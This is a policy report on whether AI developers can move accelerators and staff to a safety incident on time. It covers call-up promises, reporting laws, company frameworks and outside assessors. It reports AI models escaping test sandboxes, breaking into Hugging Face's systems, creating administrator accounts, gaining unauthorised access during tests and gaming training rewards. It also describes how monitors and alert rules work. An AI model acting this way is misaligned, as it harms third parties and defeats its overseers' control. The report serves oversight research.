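# Verifying that AI developers can redirect safety compute and staff to an incident on time

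## What is promised and what would have to be shown

AI developers train and run large models on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic. They divide their accelerators and technical staff among training new models, serving customers and doing research, only some of which concerns safety. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or comes close to it, and its developer must respond. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI described in a technical report the next month. A developer responding to an incident may need to move computing power and skilled people from other work within hours or days.

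Governments, insurers and the public may want to know beforehand whether the redirected compute and staff would arrive in time. Few authors have written about this exact question. The evidence comes mostly from AI companies' accounts of their own incidents and from other industries that time their emergency responders, and the rest is inference.

### The work an incident creates

Investigators have to establish what the model did, and the records are very large. Every run of a model leaves a transcript of what it read, how it reasoned and which actions it took. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a search of such transcripts in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. It later found that it had missed a batch containing the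 fourth incident, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A crude first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This review runs on accelerators because a model has to read each flagged transcript. People still needed time to judge the worst cases. After a fuller analysis, Anthropic revised its early conclusion that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The search grew more than three-thousandfold, which suggests that a developer cannot know on the first day how many accelerators an incident will need.

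Researchers also rerun the model. Anthropic's staff restarted Claude from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it still attacked. They built simulations of the incidents and tested newer models in them. Such experiments require researchers to design them and accelerators to run them many times.

Monitors are automated systems that watch other models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity they watch. The monitors run on accelerators, but people have to answer the alerts.

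A developer may also roll a model back, which means resuming training from an earlier saved version. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after staff noticed that the model was gaming its rewards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff had to fix the training tasks, and repeating the lost training took accelerators.

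People do most of the work of rebuilding the isolated environments in which models run. OpenAI's responders reinstalled compromised machines, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding an entire cluster. Anthropic was also limited by staff time in the spring of 2026, months before it discovered its own incidents. Faulty training environments were piling up faster than its staff could judge and repair them, and the company froze all changes to those environments for about a month. More accelerators alone would not have cleared the backlog, because each flagged environment needed a human decision.

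The division of the work into chips and people is an inference from the tasks the two companies describe; neither company makes it. If it is right, a promise of only chips or only people would leave much of the response undone.

### Three promises that are easy to confuse

A developer with 200,000 accelerators could promise that 20,000 of them will always go to safety work. This is a standing share, a fixed part of a resource that is always used for safety. The developer could keep that promise and still have none of the 20,000 free for an incident if long-running safety research already occupies them all. Sending them anyway would take them away from that research.

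The developer could instead keep 20,000 accelerators in reserve, either idle or running work that it can interrupt at once. Interrupting a job to give its accelerators to another is called preemption, and it makes a reserve much cheaper than leaving the accelerators idle. A reserve gives the developer the means to respond but does not oblige the developer to use it.

In a call-up promise, a developer commits to move a stated amount of a resource to an incident within a stated time. The developer might keep the promise by drawing on a reserve, or by stopping a training run and using those chips. It can make a call-up promise without also promising a standing share of the resource.

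Each promise also needs different evidence. An auditor could check a standing share from a year's usage records and a reserve by inspecting the cluster on any day. A call-up happens only during a real or staged incident.

Whichever promise a developer makes, an outsider needs to know the baseline, which is the amount of the resource that was already going to safety before the incident. The additionality of the response is how much it adds to that baseline. A developer whose monitors already occupy thousands of accelerators could count those toward its promised 20,000 on the day of an incident, even though it had not redirected any of them. Safety compute, meaning accelerator time that goes to making models safe or to responding to an incident, has no agreed boundary, so the developer could do this without making a false statement.

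### Why a pause is not a redirection

Stopping a training run frees accelerators but does not ensure that they are used for safety work. They may sit idle, or the scheduler may assign them to the next job in the queue, which could be another training run. Before they can be used to respond to an incident, someone must have a safety job ready, with access to the right model and data and a secure enough environment to run it in.

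After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller-scale training continued throughout. On 18 August many jobs involving Astra, its upcoming model, were still waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs first. That order implies that the pause had stopped some safety work too. In its 18 August post, OpenAI did not report how many accelerators the pause had freed or what they were then used for.

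A similar doubt arose in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for the company's next model. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and computing power on their later training stages. The commenter had no evidence of this, but a company could do it and still keep a promise to delay pretraining.

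### The parts of a promise that an outsider could check

A call-up promise needs seven parts before anyone can test it. The example in the table is invented and does not describe any real developer: **20,000 accelerators out of 200,000, and 60 qualified staff, within 24 hours of a declared incident, for 14 days.**

| Part | What the developer has to state | The invented promise |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Which resource will move: accelerator time, staff time or something else in kind, such as access to a model | Accelerators and staff |
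| Amount | A number, and the total from which it comes | 20,000 of 200,000 accelerators; 60 people |
| Quality | The type of chip and how closely the chips are linked; the skills and system permissions of the staff | "Qualified" staff, with no definition; nothing about the chips |
| Trigger | The event or decision that obliges the developer to act and starts the clock | A declared incident |
| Deadline | The time by which the resource must be at work | 24 hours |
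| Duration | How long it must stay | 14 days |
| Who decides | Who can declare the incident, and who can end the response | Open |

Running 20,000 accelerators, a tenth of the developer's fleet, for 14 days comes to 6.72 million accelerator-hours. If the 60 staff cover the whole day in three eight-hour shifts, only 20 are at work at any moment, and fewer when anyone takes a day off.

Real commitments tend to have only some of these parts. Under a rule that OpenAI adopted after its incident, the most serious monitoring alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule has a trigger, a deadline and a group of people who decide, but no amount, because pausing an activity does not require moving any resources.

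A developer can commit to reassigning staff until a condition is met, rather than until a set date. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, again before it knew of its incidents, and reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This is arguably better for a real emergency than a fixed 14 days, since nobody knows at the start how long the work will last. But it is harder for an outsider to check, because the company both writes the criteria and judges whether a team has met them.

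Quality is the part most open to dispute. Chips scattered across several sites work well for reviewing transcripts but may be of little use for retraining a large model, which needs many chips with fast links between them. Staff also vary in how useful they are for a given task. Anthropic found that its own human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Sixty people who lack the relevant experience, or permission to open the relevant systems, would meet the headcount in the invented promise but contribute little.

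### When the clock starts

Four steps lie between the start of the harm and a useful response. A person or an automated system must pick up a sign of trouble (detection). Someone with authority must decide that it is an incident (declaration). The developer must free the accelerators and staff from their current work (release). Engineers must then load models and data, set up secure environments and brief the reassigned staff (preparation). Mobilisation time runs from the trigger until the resource is doing useful work on the incident, so the choice of trigger determines how many of these steps are counted.

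The same response can meet or miss a deadline depending on when the clock starts. Suppose, with invented figures, that detection takes 48 hours, declaration 10, release 4 and preparation 16. If the clock starts at declaration, mobilisation takes 20 hours and the developer meets a 24-hour deadline with four hours to spare. If it starts at the first alert, mobilisation takes 30 hours and the developer misses the deadline by six. Counted from the beginning of the harm, the total is 78 hours.

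In a real incident, harm can begin days before the response does. According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July 2026. The alert that set off OpenAI's response came more than eight days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 that day, and on 20 July they found evidence linking the activity to Hugging Face. A 24-hour deadline counted from the first extraction would have passed a week before OpenAI began to respond.

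An alert is also an ambiguous starting point for the deadline. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to a security test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had detected the activity but had not declared an incident. If a promise took effect only on declaration, the response period would not have begun, and the developer would not have broken the promise.

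If the clock starts when the developer declares an incident, the start is easy to date, but the developer can keep its promise by declaring late. The developer doesn't control when the harm begins, but investigators often establish that only in hindsight. An alert is timestamped automatically, but starting the clock there could require the developer to move 20,000 accelerators for every false alarm. The invented promise starts the clock at declaration, so its 24 hours cover release and preparation but nothing earlier.

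When the clock stops must be defined as carefully as when it starts. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of models most responsible, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. These are containment dates, so they don't measure how fast OpenAI could have put accelerators to work on the investigation. Preparation may also be slow because the incident can damage the environments in which the safety work would run. OpenAI restored a limited, secure way of running code fairly quickly, but then had to examine its paused jobs one at a time.

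### Kept, and able to be kept

To check after an incident whether the developer kept its promise, an outsider would need records of when the incident was declared, which jobs started on which accelerators, who worked on the response, and what the baseline had been the week before. Most of these records belong to the developer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's pretraining delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The commentator does accept that something moved, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is some evidence for the delay, but the dates still come from Anthropic alone.

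Showing beforehand that a developer could keep its promise is a different task, and past compliance may not help with it at all. A developer that has never declared an incident has never broken the invented promise, so its record would be perfect whether it could move 20,000 accelerators in a day or none. The evidence has to concern capacity: whether preemption works at that scale, whether 60 suitable people would answer a call at night, and whether secure environments are ready.

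Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Affirmative safety* that developers should bear the burden of showing regulators, in advance, that their activities keep risks below set limits. Under their proposal, developers may also have to show that they can respond to emergencies, for example with plans for detecting sudden risks, notifying officials and shutting down a dangerous system. The paper does not discuss moving accelerators or staff, so applying its principle to a call-up promise extends it.

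Evidence of capacity also goes out of date. A developer that could free 20,000 accelerators in March may have committed them to paying customers by September, and the engineers who knew how to free them may have left.

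## What companies have promised in writing, what the law requires and who may check

Laws in Europe and the United States require AI developers to report incidents to the authorities by set deadlines, some as short as a day. None of the duties described below requires a developer to have accelerators or staff at work by a given time. OpenAI's rule on monitoring alerts operates on a scale of minutes, but it covers when staff should stop an activity. However, a developer that promised in its published safety policy to redirect compute and staff on time could face a penalty in California for breaking that promise.

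### Deadlines for filing a report

The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most heavily trained general-purpose models, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show compliance with the Act another way. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Code and California's law for staff at AI companies. Kodama and Chen work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour.

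Signatories to the Code commit to resource their risk management teams appropriately. This is a standing duty, and Kodama and Chen's summary of it includes no figure or deadline. A regulator might use it against a developer whose safety team was plainly too small. It would be harder to use against one whose team was large enough in ordinary weeks but got no help in an emergency. The Code is more specific about model testing. Evaluation teams should have adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and the recommended minimum is twenty business days of access before a model's release. Developers can schedule that work months ahead, unlike the response to an incident.

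Signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must then send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

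Those reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures the developer took or recommends. The developer must keep its documentation for at least five years. Investigators could later use such records to reconstruct a redirection if the developer wrote down which accelerators and staff it moved and when.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The statute, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model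 deceptively subverting its developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke deception.

A deadline that runs from when the developer discovers an incident leaves it almost as much room for judgement as one that runs from when it declares an incident. On 27 June 2026, for example, OpenAI staff let a test continue after it triggered an alert, and it is arguable whether OpenAI had discovered an incident at that point.

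California's ordinary 15-day reporting deadline is also long for an emergency. Suppose a developer declares an incident as soon as it discovers it, and keeps the invented promise to redirect 20,000 accelerators within 24 hours and for 14 days. Those 14 days could be over by the time the report is due, so the state might first hear of the incident after the developer had completed the redirection or failed to redirect anything.

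New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires more detailed safety frameworks from developers. Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar to SB 53. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

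A developer could file a first incident report with the EU, California or New York using only a few engineers and lawyers, without redirecting any accelerators. The shorter reporting deadlines may still help indirectly, because a regulator that hears of an incident within one or three days can ask what the developer is doing about it while there is still time to do more.

### Promises in company policies

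SB 53 also makes some of a company's own promises binding. Every developer above the 10^26 threshold with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which is a policy on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If a developer put the hypothetical promise to move 20,000 accelerators within 24 hours into its framework, it would be legally required to keep it.

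The penalty may be small compared with the cost of complying. At an assumed $2 each, the 6.72 million accelerator-hours in the invented promise are worth about $13.4 million. But a breach would be hard to hide from engineers who saw the accelerators stay on a training run. California law protects employees in the state from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53. Kodama and Chen include breaches of a developer's published safety policy as examples of such violations.

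Companies base their frameworks largely on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development. OpenAI can hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, so a promise about release doesn't need a deadline. A promise about incidents does, because the company can't postpone an incident that has already begun.

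Other company promises are incomplete in different ways. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to safety research, but this was a standing share that was not tied to any incident. Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but that was a promise to stop work, not to redirect compute or staff, and the company dropped it when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

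In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They made voluntary commitments to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

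### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced the fastest of these deadlines after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company monitors its models with small detectors that inspect internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

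OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the three teams that the system pages then have the 30 minutes described earlier to rule it out or pause the activity. About an hour may therefore pass between detection and the pause, even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI describes the alert time as an aim and the pause as an expectation, and has attached no penalty to missing either.

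OpenAI requires the monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

This deadline covers stopping work, not supplying resources, because a pause needs no extra accelerators. The rule also works well when staff cannot tell whether the alarm is real, because they should stop anyway. A duty to supply resources has no such default action, because 20,000 accelerators may arrive on time with nothing useful to run if nobody yet knows what went wrong.

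The rule comes close to a promise to call up staff, because members of three teams have to answer a page and reach a judgement within half an hour. But OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of people, the skills required or any record of response times, and it describes no automatic pause if nobody answers a page.

The table compares these texts with the main parts of a call-up promise.

| Text | Resource | Amount | Trigger | Deadline | Checker |
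|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, resourcing duty | Resources for risk management teams | "Appropriate" | None; the duty is permanent | None | European AI Office |
| EU Code, incident reports | None; a report is due | None | A serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | European AI Office |
| SB 53, incident reports | None; a report is due | None | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority |
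| SB 53, company framework | Whatever the developer promises | Whatever the developer promises | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | State authorities, with employees free to report breaches |
| RAISE Act, incident reports | None; a report is due | None | A safety incident | 72 hours | New York authorities |
| SB 315, audits | None; an audit is due | None | Annual revenue above $500 million | Duty begins 1 January 2028 | Independent auditor whom the developer commissions |
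| White House Accord | None; outside assessment | None | None | None | External auditor or evaluator |
| OpenAI's alert rule | The attention of three teams | No number | Highest-priority alert | 30 minutes to rule out a violation, or pause | OpenAI |

Only the row for company frameworks allows a full call-up promise, and the developer would have to specify every part of it itself.

### How outsiders grade the documents

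In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for companies' frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It found no information in public documents for any of five American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies may have unpublished plans. OpenAI told the institute in a survey that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas. It also said it could quickly return users worldwide to an earlier version of a model, and had done so after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

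Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that it could replace a released model with an earlier version everywhere within 12 hours, and that it had tested a full replacement in the past year. It also reported at least one live emergency drill in that time, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. These claims come closer to evidence of capacity than anything else in the institute's findings, because they include a deadline and a test. But they rest on Z.ai's own survey answer, and the deadline is for withdrawing a model, which is a different task from moving accelerators to an investigation.

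The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. These grades combine research, governance, transparency and other matters, so a good one is weak evidence that a company could respond quickly to an incident.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for decisions and oversight. A criterion scored 0% if the framework did not mention it, 25% if the framework partly addressed it, and 100% if the framework met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments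 scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest for governance, at 75% against 20%. Several of the weaknesses would matter for a promise to redirect compute and staff during an incident. Most frameworks use discretionary language for major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A promise to move 20,000 accelerators "as appropriate" would specify an amount but barely oblige the company to move them.

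Some of the scores are out of date. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. They also disclosed that SaferAI, where they did the work, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

A larger limitation is that the scores reflect the frameworks as written, not whether companies followed them. A company could therefore score well while ignoring its own detailed commitments, or badly because its good practices were thinly documented. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual published summary of a model and its tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

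A careful reader of a framework can tell whether a duty exists and whether it is worded clearly enough for anyone to know when the company has broken it, but not whether the promised resource exists. For example, a framework that promised 60 responders within a day might get full marks even if half the people on the rota had since left the company.

### Who may look inside

Outsiders need access to a developer to check its safety compute and staff, and few have a legal right to that access. Under the EU Code, signatories must engage independent external evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", but those evaluators test the models rather than the developer's compute and staffing. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually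 every three months, but they write the summaries themselves.

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will come closer to checking whether a developer can redirect compute and staff on time, because they will examine whether a company complies with its duties. But a compliance audit can presumably cover only those duties, so if a company has never promised to redirect compute and staff in an incident, its auditor would have no such promise to check. According to MINT Research, AVERI, an AI auditing institute that backed the Illinois bill, has argued that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. For a promise of this kind, that information would include the cluster's job records and the on-call rotas.

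Courts can also compel a company to hand over records, though usually after the harm has occurred. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The widest access on offer to outside assessors is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such access could help a great deal with verification, because an employee with the right permissions can see which jobs are running on the accelerators and ask the engineers on call whether they have ever had to clear a large part of the cluster.

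Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. It is unclear whether Faculty has started. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

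OpenAI has published more detail. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, and each has a defined subject:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
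- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of these remits covers how OpenAI allocates its accelerators or whether it has enough responders on call. In the newsletter commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects more broadly that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The most relevant work is a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on its scope. It might show how reliably the monitors detect trouble, which the 30-minute rule depends on.

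The six-week programme had also barely begun when OpenAI announced it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives early December as the start. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had earlier spent six days in total on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team that small would struggle to audit a cluster's job records as well.

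The earlier exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) may be a better model for checking resources. Developers gave METR access to their most capable models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, independent of model releases. Questions about spare accelerators and on-call staff would fit more easily into that format than into a study of one training run. However, the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

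Restrictions on talking to staff would especially hinder anyone checking whether responders are ready. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list.

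The terms that thezvi quotes also limit what Apollo can publish. If an engineer told Apollo's team that nobody had ever rehearsed preemption on more than a few hundred accelerators, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

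Transluce negotiated a similar safeguard for access. Its staff may ask OpenAI for more than the agreed models, tests and transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce's current assessment does not cover job records or on-call rotas. If a later assessor with the same terms asked for them and was refused, the refusal would at least become public.

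## What happened when AI companies moved compute and staff to safety

Since 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced two large shifts of compute or staff towards safety. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power in 2023, and stopped part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic reassigned engineers in April 2026 and more staff in November, when it also delayed training its next model. Only OpenAI's July 2026 shift began as a response to an incident. The other three are still useful evidence of who decides such moves, roughly how long they take and how much outsiders can learn about them.

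### OpenAI's 20% pledge, 2023–24

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI committed a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Ten months after the announcement, it disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work.

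The words "to date" meant that the 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its fleet of accelerators grew tenfold by 2027 (a hypothetical figure), 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the fleet. The pledge also didn't specify how much compute OpenAI had to provide in any one year. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%, and described several schedules that would fit the wording. The table lists these schedules as percentages of the computing that the accelerators secured by July 2023 could do in a year. The last row is one example of a schedule that leaves most of the compute until the end.

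| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading of the pledge yields four times as much compute as the other two. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, nobody could show before the middle of 2027, three years after it disbanded the team, that it had broken the pledge.

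It was also unclear who should receive the compute. The 2023 announcement called the Superalignment team OpenAI's main bet in basic research, but said that many teams would contribute. In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the commitment, which it had always meant to cover safety efforts across the company over "a multi-year period". The announcement partly supports this reply, because it dedicated the compute to a research problem and not to one team. But company-wide safety efforts are broader than the control of superintelligent systems. They could include work to make current products behave well, which OpenAI would have needed to do anyway. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 20% was new without knowing how much compute OpenAI was already using for safety in July 2023.

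Kahn also reports that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and that between budgets, researchers with new projects could request "flex" compute, GPU capacity beyond their allocation. According to his sources, senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

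Flex compute resembles an incident call-up more closely than the 20% pledge does, because a team asks for accelerators at short notice and a manager decides whether to release them. OpenAI evidently had a procedure for moving accelerators within a quarter, but managers could refuse requests. Their refusals are only weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an incident, because the team wanted the compute for research and the same managers might have approved a request during an emergency.

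The sources also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win compute for it. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the compute shortage then got worse, while a sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute fell because one person lost his influence, even though the written pledge had not changed.

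These people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or company shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former staff who criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so. Leike spoke under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement and the anonymous accounts make a shortage very likely. However, nobody outside OpenAI examined the usage records that would show its size, and the senators received only the company's assurance.

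### Anthropic's reassignment of engineers in April 2026

Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences in early April 2026. The effort took priority over other projects, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and employees were using so many autonomous agents that older methods of controlling and monitoring access no longer worked well. Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers and moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Its product teams stopped developing most new features.

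Anthropic moved these people because it expected trouble, not in response to the incidents it disclosed in July, and it could choose when to start. It described the reassignment in a 31 August post about those incidents, but dated most of the security work before July. Most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer.

The April effort is good evidence that a developer can redirect a large group of skilled staff for months. Anthropic gave the number of engineers, where they came from, what they worked on and when they could return. It also listed results, such as blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. An auditor with access could check many of these results directly, which might be easier than establishing who worked on what in April.

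Anthropic left out several facts that matter for an emergency. It did not report how many product engineers it had in total, how many people already worked on security, or how many researchers moved. Moving 150 engineers would be drastic if the company had 300, but not if it had 3,000. Anthropic also did not report how long the engineers needed to become useful. Someone who started in the second week of April and needed two weeks to learn the systems would still have helped considerably by June, but would be too late in an incident with a 24-hour deadline.

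Staff who repair systems they already know may need much less preparation. During that April's freeze on changes to its training environments, Anthropic asked the environments' builders to test and fix them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating, and Anthropic reinstated the flagged environments only after they were repaired. The builders could presumably start at once because they did not have to learn someone else's code or wait for permission to open it.

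The security drive also failed to cover evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran for Anthropic. The July incidents arose in one of these outside evaluations, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. Anthropic could therefore have fully kept a promise to put 150 engineers on security by a certain date while the next failure developed in an area those engineers were not checking.

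After finding the incidents, Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. During these pauses, its staff built automated classifiers to detect a model that was trying to escape from its environment or had unexpectedly reached the internet. When a classifier detects this in an evaluation, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review. Anthropic did not say how many people or accelerators the safety work involved.

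The word "pause" caused some confusion in August 2026. On 19 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, saw no need to pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic wrote that it had stopped some of its training environments for weeks. Both statements can be true if a pause means halting an entire training run, but a company that promised to pause would have to specify whether it meant the entire run or only some environments.

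### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack

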